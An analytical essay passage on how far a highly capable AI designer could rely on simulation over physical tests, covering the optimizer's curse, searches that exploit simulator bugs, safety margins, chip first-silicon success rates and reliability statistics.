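Engineers can also search for the conditions where their models differ most and run a physical test there. The small-angle formula for a pendulum's period and Bernoulli's correction to it differ by about 0.2% at 10 degrees but by 15% at 90 degrees. One careful timing at 90 degrees rules out the simple formula and shows that the correction isn't exact. A computer would find that angle instantly. But both formulas leave out air drag, so comparing them wouldn't lead engineers to test for it.

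### What a superhuman designer could change

A far more capable designer could create this diversity on purpose. It could build simulators on different approximations, train them on separate data, and look for conditions where their predictions disagree. It could also list every known physical effect that its equations leave out and estimate how large each one might be. The list would include van der Waals attraction and gas trapped in a heat shield.

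Hardware engineers already work somewhat like this. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They point out that hardware designers look for such common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail separately.

Running many copies of the designer would add less. Ten simulators built by ten copies of one AI are more like the single-model groups that Nogueira and colleagues tested than like the work of ten separate teams. The designer could tell its copies to work differently, but it would choose the differences itself, so all ten simulators could omit an effect it had never considered.

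Some omissions would remain even with a perfect list. Two possible worlds could differ in whether a certain effect exists, yet give the same results for every measurement made so far. Any method that works only from those measurements makes the same prediction for both worlds, so where the effect matters, the prediction must be wrong in at least one of them. More simulators don't help, because they all start from the same measurements.

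The designer could still think of the effect and allow for it. Suppose the strip of material has an unknown source inside, but all existing data come from strips without one. Simulators that leave out the source will all predict a concentration of zero in the middle. A careful designer would report the range of sa²/(8D) over every source strength s it considers possible, and recommend measuring the concentration in the middle.

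## Does a stronger designer exploit more of its simulator's errors?

A designer usually compares many designs in a simulator and keeps the one with the best predicted performance. This favours designs whose performance the simulator overestimates, so searching harder can widen the gap between predicted and actual performance.

### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose that 100 wings are equally good, and that a simulator scores each one with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The wing with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favor, and on average the simulator overrates it by about 2.5σ. With a million equally good wings, it overrates the winner by about 4.9σ. The same simulator would show no bias in a test on randomly chosen wings.

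Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even with only three options, their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) puts it at 0.85σ when the options are equally good, and at 0.54σ when their true values are one σ apart, because the choice then depends less on luck. They had first published 0.22σ for the second case because of an error in their simulation.

Real designs differ in quality. Suppose their true qualities and the simulator's errors are unrelated and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of σ. Then, on average, half of the winner's predicted advantage over a typical design is real and half is error.

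| Candidates | Overrating, if all are equally good | Predicted advantage, if quality varies | Real advantage, if quality varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.5σ | 1.8σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 5.4σ | 2.7σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 6.9σ | 3.4σ |

So a designer that searches a million candidates misjudges its chosen design by more than one that searches 100, but still finds a better design. The error grows slowly, since searching ten thousand times as many candidates only doubles it.

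The problem is worse when a simulator's errors are larger for unusual designs, because a wide search reaches more of those designs. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model is arbitrarily accurate on past data, but the option with the best predicted result achieves nothing. The same could happen with an engine whose power rises steadily with speed until a shaft breaks in the last one percent of the range. A straight line would fit the whole range almost perfectly, but the speed with the highest predicted power would break the shaft.

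A search will also tend to remove any feature whose sole purpose is to protect against an effect the simulator leaves out. The honeycomb in Orion's older heat shield kept cracks from spreading. In a model without cracking, it would only have added weight, so someone using that model to find the lightest shield would have had no reason to keep it.

A designer that improves a machine one change at a time has the same problem. Suppose a change makes the machine worse by e, and the error in the change's estimated effect has a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that revise themselves, calculates that the average error in those cases is about 1.53e. The designer then accepts a loss of e, believing it has gained about half of e.

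### Designs that depended on a bug

An evolutionary algorithm copies the best-scoring designs with random changes, scores the copies and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use such algorithms. Karl Sims used one in the 1990s to breed virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator advanced time by a simple rule that worked well for ordinary motion but built up errors when something moved fast. Some creatures twitched small parts of their bodies, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When Sims bred creatures to jump, some knocked two corners of their bodies together, which set off a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

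In 1997 a researcher named Feldt used the same kind of search to find software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The search found nearly perfect solutions almost at once. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures eventually moved in ways that obeyed the laws of physics. A group of physicists used a search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but it put all the atoms at the same point. They patched their energy model to forbid this, got results that broke another physical law, and gave up on the collaboration.

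Lehman and his co-authors chose these stories because they were surprising, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. They show that a search needs no understanding of a simulator to find its faults. But most of the faults were in the code or the numerical method, and an AI could find and fix those without a laboratory.

### Wings, cars and drug molecules

More recent studies have measured the gap. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and conventional search programs look for wings with a high lift-to-drag ratio. A learned simulator scored a wing in about a second, while a solver took about two hours on 16 processor cores. Each search could run the solver up to 32 times.

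One agent's first wing had a predicted ratio of 32.76, and the solver gave 32.06. The agent searched further with the learned simulator and found a wing with a predicted ratio of 35.70, for which the solver gave 33.15. The second wing was better, as in the table above, but the overestimate had more than tripled, from 0.70 to 2.55. Another agent moved to a worse wing. Its predicted ratio rose from 18.30 to 19.08, but the solver's result fell from 16.04 to 15.74.

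*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast for wing cross-sections. Its learned simulator's average error in drag can be as low as 0.37%. In a search for a high lift-to-drag ratio, the simulator and the solver differed by about 9% for the best design and by up to 18% for some other shapes along the way. Part of the increase comes from the ratio itself, which divides one uncertain number by another. When the shapes had to have low drag in several flight conditions at once, the difference was at most 2.67% for the best designs. In a separate search for low-drag cars, every search method found some with excellent scores and a rear end that drooped implausibly towards the ground. The team had no solver to check these cars with.

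Both studies compared one simulator with another, so they don't show how the designs would do in a wind tunnel. Drug researchers have laboratory results for molecules they chose using docking programs, which score how well a molecule would fit into a protein. Practical Fragments (2024), a blog on drug discovery, describes molecules that "cheat" the scoring formula, ranking among the best but proving completely inactive in the laboratory. Such molecules are rare, but they can fill more of the top of the list as the search grows. If a flaw in the formula gives one molecule in a million an unbeatable score, a search of 1,000 molecules will almost certainly find none. A search of a billion will find about 1,000, perhaps more than the laboratory can afford to test.

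Even so, larger searches have produced better results. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, looked for molecules that block a bacterial enzyme. In laboratory tests, 2% of the chosen molecules worked when the researchers had searched 99 million, 25% when they had searched 1.7 billion and 37% when they had searched 13.2 billion. In their experience, false hits start to appear above roughly the top one in a million. They chose molecules from across the top one in 250,000, partly by hand. These results cover only one enzyme, which the team knew unusually well, and experience probably explains some of the improvement. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports more potent molecules from a larger search on another protein, but researchers had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search.

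### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to stay near the data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures how far a new wing is from the 20 most similar wings in the training data and forbids any that is too far. The WingBench agent with the prediction of 35.70 used a milder version, subtracting points in proportion to the distance. Its next wing scored 33.40 in the solver, up from 33.15, and the one after that was no better. This defence rules out good unusual designs along with bad ones, so it gives up much of what people hope to get from a superhuman designer. It also wouldn't have saved the engine, because the speed that broke the shaft was inside the range of the data.

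A designer can also score each design with several models and use only the lowest score. If three models have independent errors and all the designs are equally good, the top-scoring design of a million is overrated by about 2.4σ, down from 4.9σ with one model. This doesn't reduce an error that all three models share. Using three models also takes three times as much computation, and relying on the lowest score can lead the designer to pass over good designs. In WingBench, one agent put off testing a family of wings partly because a set of models it had built scored them poorly. The agent's models predicted 22.91 for the wing it eventually tested, while the original learned simulator predicted 24.85 and the solver gave 24.89.

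Applying the second model only to the top-ranked candidates takes less computation. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports that, for nine proteins, rescoring the top molecules with a different kind of calculation lowered the ranks of inactive molecules and left the true hits relatively unaffected.

Another option is to subtract a margin for uncertainty from every prediction. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, tested this on the design of machine-learning models, where they could check predictions against a training result for every candidate. For each prediction, they calculated a floor that the true value should fall below only 20% of the time. The floor was reliable for randomly chosen candidates, but for those the model picked as best, the true value fell below it up to 99% of the time.

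The most reliable defence is to test the best-scoring designs and use the results to redirect the search. Yang and his co-authors compared three versions of one search program. The first sent its 32 best-scoring wings to the solver. The second used each result to decide which existing candidates to test next, and the third used the results to generate new candidates. At normal load, the first two ended with a valid wing in four searches out of ten, and the third in all ten. The third version's wings were nearly as good, with an average ratio of 33.0 against 33.2. In each of the failed searches, the solver gave no valid result for any of the 32 wings. Some of those wings may have been fine, because a different grid setting worked for 605 of 1,913 shapes that had failed at the grid stage.

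Tests like these are slow when they need hardware instead of a solver, and it takes many of them to show that a model's choices can be trusted. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its winners fail, an engineer would have to test about 300 winners without a failure. Ma and Zhao point out that this result no longer applies once the model is retrained. They also found, on artificial problems, that the predicted winners make poor training data. A model trained on them needed 1,800 examples to become as reliable as one trained on 600 chosen at random.

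### Can a capable designer correct for the effect?

A designer far more capable than people would know all this. Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy along with the name, which is to move each prediction towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the bell-curve case,

corrected value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (prediction − m)

where m is the average quality of such designs, τ is the standard deviation of their true quality and σ is that of the simulator's error. Suppose that wings of some kind have an average ratio of 20, with τ equal to 2. A wing with a prediction of 30 and an error σ of 2 has a corrected value of 25. A more familiar wing, with a prediction of only 27 but an error σ of 0.5, has a corrected value of 26.6 and is the better choice.

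Besides adjusting the numbers, the designer could ask why a creature swims so fast, trace the speed to the time step and repair the code. It could also build a better simulator. If it halved σ, the new simulator would overrate the top scorer among a million equally good designs by about as much as the old one overrated the top scorer among 100. A stronger designer might therefore be fooled less often than a weaker one. Ma and Zhao found some models whose winners became more trustworthy as the number of candidates grew, until none fell short of its predicted performance.

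This reply is strong when the designer has a fair estimate of σ for the designs it is choosing among. If σ for such an unusual wing is 4 rather than 2, the corrected value is 22 instead of 25. The designer can estimate σ for familiar wings by comparing old predictions with measurements, but σ may be quite different for the wings that a search picks out.

Yang and his co-authors tested this in WingBench by training three programs on existing records to predict which wings would fail in the solver. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the programs scored 0.65 to 0.71 on wings from the same records, but 0.41 to 0.52 on the wings that the searches proposed for low loads.

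For two models in Ma and Zhao's study, built by the same recipe, error rates on random candidates didn't predict how often each would seriously overrate the candidate it picked. On random candidates, the rates of serious overrating were nearly equal, at 24.7% and 25.2%. When each model picked the best of 1,000 candidates, one never seriously overrated its choice and the other always did.

The designer could assume larger errors for unfamiliar designs, but it would have to choose how much larger. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that such corrections are sensitive to what the analyst assumes beforehand, arguably more so after selection. If the designer sets σ at 10, the wing predicted to score 30 is corrected to 20.4 and almost any familiar wing looks better, but if it sets σ at 1, the wing is corrected to 28 and looks like a breakthrough.

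More computation can show how closely a learned simulator matches a solver, but checking the solver's own physics requires measuring a real wing. If that measurement is accurate to 0.2, the choice between 1 and 10 no longer matters much for that wing.

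## Can a designer build only what its models already predict well?

A designer that can't tell whether its simulator is right about an unusual wing can build a more ordinary one instead. Engineers have this option because they choose what to build, whereas scientists have to explain whatever occurs in nature. Engineers can keep to designs whose behaviour their models predict well, with safety margins large enough that a somewhat wrong prediction does no harm.

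Natural proteins did not evolve to fold in ways that people could predict, and working out their shapes took decades. But someone designing a new protein can consider thousands of sequences and keep one whose shape is easy to predict. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for proposing machines built atom by atom, drew this contrast between prediction and design in *Nanosystems* (1992).

If this strategy worked everywhere, an AI could build reliable hardware with imperfect simulators and few physical tests. But its best-known successes involved more testing than people tend to think, and leaving room for error can be expensive.

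### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls one version of this strategy exploratory engineering, which means designing things that nobody can build yet in order to find out what is possible. His favourite precedent is the space rocket. Nobody could make one in the early 20th century, but he points out, in a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), that engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. That was enough to convince those who studied the matter that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

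In *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, Phoenix quotes some of the method's strict rules from an appendix to *Nanosystems*. A designer must reject any device that needs a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. The aim is only to find "lower bounds to the performance achievable", so an estimate can be far too low and still serve its purpose. *Theoretical Applied Science* adds that the designs need conservative margins and mature science. It excludes dramatic improvements in long-range weather forecasting because those would have required a new theory.

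Drexler also argues that a design can survive mistakes if each part has several alternatives. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, retell his example of a machine with five essential parts, such as a motor and a vacuum pump. Each part has ten possible designs, and each of those has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one combination works is

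(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.995

This is the chance that a working machine is possible. If the designer picks one option for each part and builds the whole machine, the chance that it works is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Testing the parts separately is much better, because each part would take about two tries on average, so roughly ten small tests would produce a complete set of working parts.

The example also assumes that the alternatives fail independently. Suppose each part has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes all ten options fail, such as a mistake about the material they share. The chance that at least one combination works then falls from 99.5% to 59%.

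A designer that insists on predictable behaviour may also end up with something that no factory can produce. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, Drexler said that soft molecular machines, which assemble themselves in water, were relatively easy to make but difficult to design. Hard ones, made of materials like diamond, were simple to design, but nobody could make them. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, accepts that physical law allows such machines but objects that this is little indication of how soon anyone will have them.

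### How digital logic tolerates variation

Digital circuits are probably the most successful use of the strategy. No two transistors are exactly alike, and their behaviour drifts with temperature and age. The circuits tolerate this because each gate, the basic unit of logic, treats a range of voltages as the same signal.

Suppose a gate's output is below 0.1 volts when it means 0 and above 0.9 volts when it means 1. The next gate reads anything below 0.3 volts as 0 and anything above 0.7 as 1, so a disturbance of up to 0.2 volts does no harm. That gate's own output is again below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the disturbance doesn't build up. Disturbances do build up in an analog circuit, because the exact voltage carries the information. If each of 100 amplifiers in a row makes a signal 1% too large, the final signal is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or 2.7, times what it should be.

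An engineer designing the logic therefore only needs to know that every transistor stays within certain limits. But somebody has to establish those limits, and chip factories do this by making and measuring large numbers of test transistors.

The tolerance also uses energy. If random noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 volts, an error requires noise of ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²³. Halving all the voltages would cut the energy of each switching operation to about a quarter, but it would also halve the margin to five standard deviations and raise the probability of an error to about 1 in 3.5 million. A chip whose gates switch billions of times a second would be useless at that rate.

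### Machines that worked the first time

The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without first running a full test of the design. The bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium at another to start a chain reaction. The physicists at Los Alamos trusted the design because it was simple, and they had no uranium to spare for a test. But they had tested nearly everything except the explosion. They had fired the gun many times with dummy projectiles, measured how neutrons behave in uranium, and run brief chain reactions in small assemblies.

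They had also planned a plutonium gun, and early samples of plutonium suggested that it would work. In 1944 they measured plutonium from a nuclear reactor and found that it gave off far more stray neutrons, which would have started the reaction too soon, so they abandoned the gun. They instead built a plutonium bomb that used explosives to squeeze its core, and they tested this design in the New Mexico desert before using it.

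In a more recent example, NASA couldn't rehearse the James Webb Space Telescope's deployment under real conditions, because no chamber on Earth could hold the unfolded telescope in a cold vacuum without gravity. The telescope launched folded up on 25 December 2021, and over the next two weeks it opened a sunshield the size of a tennis court and a mirror 6.5 metres across. NASA had counted 344 single points of failure, any of which could have ruined the mission. Assuming independent failures, each had to be about 99.985% reliable for a 95% chance that all 344 would work.

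Simulation alone could not have justified such confidence. Engineers had unfolded the full-size sunshield on the ground several times, with equipment supporting its weight, and had kept the mirrors and instruments in a cold vacuum chamber for about 100 days. Tests revealed faults, including tears in the sunshield after one practice deployment and fasteners that came off its cover in 2018 during a test that imitated the noise of a launch.

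Robot controllers come closer to skipping physical tests. Simulators often get friction and contact wrong, so developers train a controller in thousands of simulated worlds with different friction, weights and delays. The training searches for the controller π with the highest average score

(1/N) Σ R(π, ξᵢ)

where N is the number of worlds, ξᵢ is the set of physical values in world i, and R measures how well the controller does there. If the real values lie somewhere within the range, a controller that copes with the whole range should cope with them too.

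OpenAI used this method in 2018 to teach a robot hand to turn a block to requested positions. The real hand typically managed 13 turns in a row, while a controller trained without the variation typically managed none. In simulation the hand typically reached the limit of 50 turns, so it still performed worse in reality even with the varied training. That training took about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with about three years without the variation. The researchers had also adjusted the simulator to match measurements of the real hand before they started.

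In 2020, researchers at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot's controller in a simulation that modeled only rigid ground, and the robot then walked through mud, snow and undergrowth. It coped because it sensed the movement of its own joints and kept correcting its steps, so it didn't need to predict accurately what the ground would do. Feedback of this kind helps when a machine has time to recover from a mistake, but Orion's heat shield had no way to correct a crack. The robot's simulation also relied on physical measurements, because the laboratory had fitted its model of the motors to data from real ones.

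### Rocket engines from a computer program

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has gone further than most in letting software design hardware. Its program, Noyron, uses rules and formulas that engineers have written into it, for example on how to cool a combustion chamber, rather than a language model. Given a fuel and a thrust, it generates the complete shape of an engine for a 3D printer.

The company fired one of these engines in Britain in June 2024. AEL's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), the test site's account, confirms that the engine burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust and ran for a long time. It also credits the design to Noyron. LEAP 71 is the source for the claim that the engine worked at the first attempt, and for most details of how much the human engineers contributed.

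The result is still impressive, since new rocket engines often fail in early tests. But 5 kilonewtons of thrust can lift only about half a tonne, and engineers have flown engines with this combination of propellants since the 1950s. Noyron's rules therefore draw on decades of physical tests by other people. The design relied on well-understood engineering, much as exploratory engineering recommends.

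LEAP 71 has since moved on to methane engines and to a 200-kilonewton aerospike, which would have 40 times the thrust of the 2024 engine. An aerospike's exhaust flows along a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. A successful first firing at that size would be much stronger evidence, because large engines are more prone to combustion instability, in which pressure waves and burning fuel reinforce each other until they damage the engine. Engineers still find this instability hard to predict. In the 1960s they fixed it in the F-1, the Moon rocket's main engine, largely by trial and error.

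### Why most chips need a second attempt

All of these machines are well known partly because they worked, so they are a poor guide to how often first attempts succeed. The chip industry offers something closer to a success rate. It also ought to suit the strategy unusually well, because digital logic tolerates physical variation and engineers have a strong reason to simulate it thoroughly. A mistake can require a new set of masks (the stencils that print the circuit), which costs tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced chips. Siemens reports that checking the design takes 49% of the time on an average chip project.

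Siemens and the Wilson Research Group regularly ask engineers how many times their chip had to go through manufacturing before it was ready for production. Each manufacturing run is a "spin", and first-silicon success means one spin was enough.

| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 5% |

The first two figures come from Siemens' *Part 12* (2021) and its later *Part 12* (2023), and the other two from its *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*. The drop from 2022 to 2024 may be partly an artefact of a change in recruitment. The survey recruited people from industry lists until 2022 and through an outside provider from 2024, according to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. The last two figures are easier to compare.

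Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on ordinary chips and 284 on chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. The 5% refers to the first group, so it represents about 16 people. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens also sells software for checking chip designs, and its *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* ends by recommending one of its products. That is a reason for some caution, although Siemens had reported success rates of around 30% for years.

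The first chip may still be useful when a design needs a second spin, and the company may have expected the respin. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another supplier of design software, as saying that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company in a hurry may prefer to make a chip early and see what is wrong with it.

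Most of the known causes of respins have little to do with unmodeled physics. Logic errors, where the circuit does the wrong thing even if every transistor behaves perfectly, were the leading cause in 2020 and 2022. They also led in 2024, according to Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*, and remained a major cause in 2026. Schirrmeister attributes 70% of respins to design errors that follow changes in the specification. An AI could in principle find every such error without a laboratory, because the circuit conflicts with what somebody wanted it to do. If the specification is wrong, the AI would also have to work out what the customer needs.

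Physical problems also cause respins. In 2020, 41% of the projects with respins reported problems with tuning analog circuits, though each project could name several causes. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*, on the 2018 survey, reports that logic and clocking flaws had become less common since 2012, but other problems had lowered the success rate. These included signals that arrived too early or late, drops in voltage, and faults where analog and digital circuits meet. Engineers have equations for all of these, but an accurate simulation usually either takes too long or depends on how much one transistor differs from the next, which the factory has to measure.

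Chips also show how a system can fail even when each of its parts is predictable. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes designs in which every block passes its checks and the software starts up in simulation, but the finished product still fails because of how the parts interact. Even without such interactions, if a chip has 1,000 blocks that fail independently and each has a 99.7% chance of being right, the whole chip has only about a 5% chance of being right.

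The survey is good evidence that building from well-understood parts doesn't ensure success at the first attempt, but weak evidence that more capable AI would need as many attempts, because many of the failures are errors of logic. About 83% of participants in the 2026 survey already used AI to check designs beyond pilot projects, but only 9% had built it broadly into their work. Harry Foster, who runs the study, says it doesn't establish any single cause for the decline in first-attempt success. Whether more capable AI would need fewer attempts matters beyond the chip industry, since better chips also help to build better AI.

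### What margins cost

Engineers can work out how much room for error they need when they know how uncertain their numbers are. If the load on a part could be up to 10% higher than predicted, and its strength up to 20% lower, the part must be stronger than the prediction requires by a factor of

(1 + 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 1.375

A safety margin may just mean more steel in a bridge, but in a rocket it can determine whether the design works at all. Suppose that a single-stage rocket needs to gain 9.3 kilometres per second to reach orbit, including losses to gravity and drag, and that its exhaust leaves at 3.5 kilometres per second. When the fuel is gone, at most e^(−9.3/3.5), or 7.0%, of its launch mass can remain, including the structure and the payload. Suppose also that the structure would make up 4.5% of the launch mass without any margin, and that its weight rises in proportion to its strength.

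| Uncertainty in strength | Margin needed | Structure | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.57 | 7.1% | cannot reach orbit |
| 20% | 1.38 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.16 | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| None | 1.10 | 5.0% | 2.1% |

Measuring the strength to within 5% instead of 20% would more than double the payload. A designer could skip the measurement, but its rocket would have to compete with one whose designer had taken it. Real rockets are less sensitive to this uncertainty because they drop empty stages on the way up, which is an example of choosing an easier problem.

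The bombs of 1945 show a similar trade-off. The untested uranium bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram fissioned. The plutonium bomb, whose design the physicists had tested, released more energy from about six kilograms of plutonium. Part of the difference came from the material, but squeezing the core, as the plutonium bomb did, was also far more efficient than firing one piece at another, as the uranium bomb did.

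Margins also protect only against the kinds of error they allow for. Orion's margins would have kept a crew safe on Artemis I despite the unexpected damage. But thicker Avcoat would not have let the trapped gas escape, and an engineer thinking only about heat would have had no reason to make the material more permeable. Training a robot or optimizing a wing across many simulated conditions has the same limitation. It removes a design that the simulator overrates only if the design fails when one of the varied quantities changes.

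Competition tends to use up design margins. Sathish Balasubramanian of Siemens says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mixed Messages Complicate Mixed-Signal* that analog circuits used to be slow and have big margins, and engineers could shield them from the rest of the chip. Now they often have to share a piece of silicon with fast digital circuits, and some teams see a large gap between intended and actual performance. In the same article, Rozalia Beica of the chipmaker Rapidus says the first-time success rate of chips with analog parts is 10 to 15% below that of purely digital ones.

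One remedy is to put the analog circuits on a small separate chip, made with an older manufacturing process that engineers have measured thoroughly, and connect it to the digital part. Beica says that this reduces variation and makes checking simpler. But packing the chips closely together or stacking them creates heat and mechanical stress that separate chips don't undergo. Balasubramanian says that people don't know how the stress from stacking affects performance. A designer that used only tested models would have to place the chips side by side, with longer connections between them, until somebody else had built and measured a stack.

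## How many physical tests would remain, and how fast could they be run?

Engineers measure stacks of chips for different reasons. They might want to find out whether stacking has effects that nobody expected, or to measure an effect they already know about, such as how much stress slows a transistor. Or they might have to show a customer that fewer than one stack in 10,000 will fail. These jobs need very different numbers of tests, and a more intelligent designer would save many tests on some and hardly any on others.

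### What a test adds to a simulation

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that models can surprise researchers, but experiments can also confound them by producing results that existing theory can't explain. Researchers can in principle trace even a model's odd outputs back to what went into the model. Morgan was writing about economics, where people in laboratory experiments kept making choices that didn't fit the theory. Experimenters first tried to eliminate the pattern by changing the experiment, and later accepted that it was real.

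An experiment can confound people only if its design allows unexpected results. Morgan lists "over-tamed behaviour" as the typical danger in designing one. NASA's overheated ground tests of the Orion heat shield had this fault, even though they physically tested the real material.

Morgan thinks experiments support stronger conclusions because they use the same material as the world outside. The philosopher Wendy Parker replied in 2009 that what matters is whether the two systems are similar in the relevant ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), she thinks a good simulation of the solar system predicts the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. An earlier version of the entry gives an example that doesn't fit Morgan's view well. An engineer who simulates a silicon device on a silicon processor is using the same material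 as the device, but she is still running a simulation.

*The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation* (Roush 2017) gives a more useful rule. If two investigators know the same things, and the answer to their question depends partly on something neither knows, the one who runs an experiment is better off than the one who runs a simulation. Roush's example is Geiger and Marsden, who fired alpha particles at thin gold foil around 1909. Nobody knew then how positive charge was distributed inside an atom. A programmer simulating the experiment would have had to assume a distribution, and the result would have depended on that guess. Geiger and Marsden didn't need to assume one, because the actual distribution in the gold atoms affected how the particles were deflected.

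Roush accepts that physical tests lose their advantage when we already know everything relevant. A test is then useful only as a check, since "it is a different thing to know that you know". The sample must also be the right kind of thing, even if something else looks more similar. Green jadeite looks more like green nephrite than like lavender jadeite, but lavender jadeite is the better guide to its density.

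This leaves plenty for a powerful AI to discover without a laboratory. In *The Argument from Surprise*, Currie (2017) describes two sources of surprise in science, new observations and new connections between things people already know. An AI that has read everything should be very good at finding those connections.

### Which tests can intelligence save?

Intelligence probably saves the most physical tests when an engineer already knows which quantity to measure. In the strip of material with an unknown source inside, a sensor in the middle receives a signal 5.3 times as strong as one placed a twentieth of the way across. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings, so the badly placed sensor needs about 28 readings to match one from the middle. A designer can work this out on paper, and may also find that somebody has already published the value or that a calculation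 is accurate enough.

The savings are less predictable when engineers are looking for unknown effects. If an effect appears in one in 20 of the test conditions, 20 tests chosen at random have a 64% chance of finding it. A designer that already suspects the effect may need only one test. But if the designer has never thought of the effect, it has no particular reason to choose the right conditions, and tests under other conditions won't reveal the effect, however many it runs.

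Intelligence saves the least when someone has to demonstrate reliability by testing alone. If a machine fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. This is why the earlier example of a model's winning designs needed about 300 tests to rule out a 1% failure rate. The last column below assumes the pace of one rocket-engine campaign, 26 firings in seven weeks.

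| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 26 trials in seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 155 years |

One failure during testing raises the last requirement to about 47,000 trials, even if the engineer changes nothing. If she repairs the fault, she has a new machine, and the repair may have introduced another fault. The required number of trials is the same whether a person or a superintelligence designed the machine. A better designer may well produce a more reliable machine, but a lower failure rate takes longer to demonstrate.

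### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to meet far stricter limits. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That isn't excessive, since they calculate that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

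They show that if a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer has no other information, the chance that it will last a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a given time without failing has even odds of lasting as long again. Even odds of lasting another billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

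Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, the first failure would take about 114,000 years with ten copies on test and 114 years with 10,000. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

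Today a data centre might run ten million copies of a small control program, which would cut the average wait to about six weeks. But the program needs inputs, and if a simulator supplies them, the test covers only the conditions that the simulator models. Testing an engine in the same way would require building ten million of them.

Running a system to find its faults also becomes less productive over time, because the common faults show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A more capable AI could help a great deal here, because it could find some of these faults by reading the code.

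### What earlier evidence can replace

Nobody tests most products from complete ignorance. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula that includes earlier evidence, the chance of lasting a further time t becomes

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

where b is the weight of that evidence, expressed as hours of running without a failure. Suppose that an engineer tests a machine for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will last another million. She needs a b of 999,000, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the evidence. Nearly everything depends on whether she is entitled to the other 999,000 hours.

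They might come from similar machines already in service. The engineer then has to assume that the new machine resembles the old ones in every way that matters, and for software Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity. She might also rely on the designer's record. If a design method has succeeded n times out of n, and she started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

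(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes give 92%, and 1,000 give 99.9%. An AI that designed thousands of products could build up such a record much faster than a human team. But each product counts as a success only once people know it is reliable, which takes time, and the record is weak evidence about a product unlike the earlier ones. A mathematical proof can also supply evidence, but it applies to a description of the machine and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

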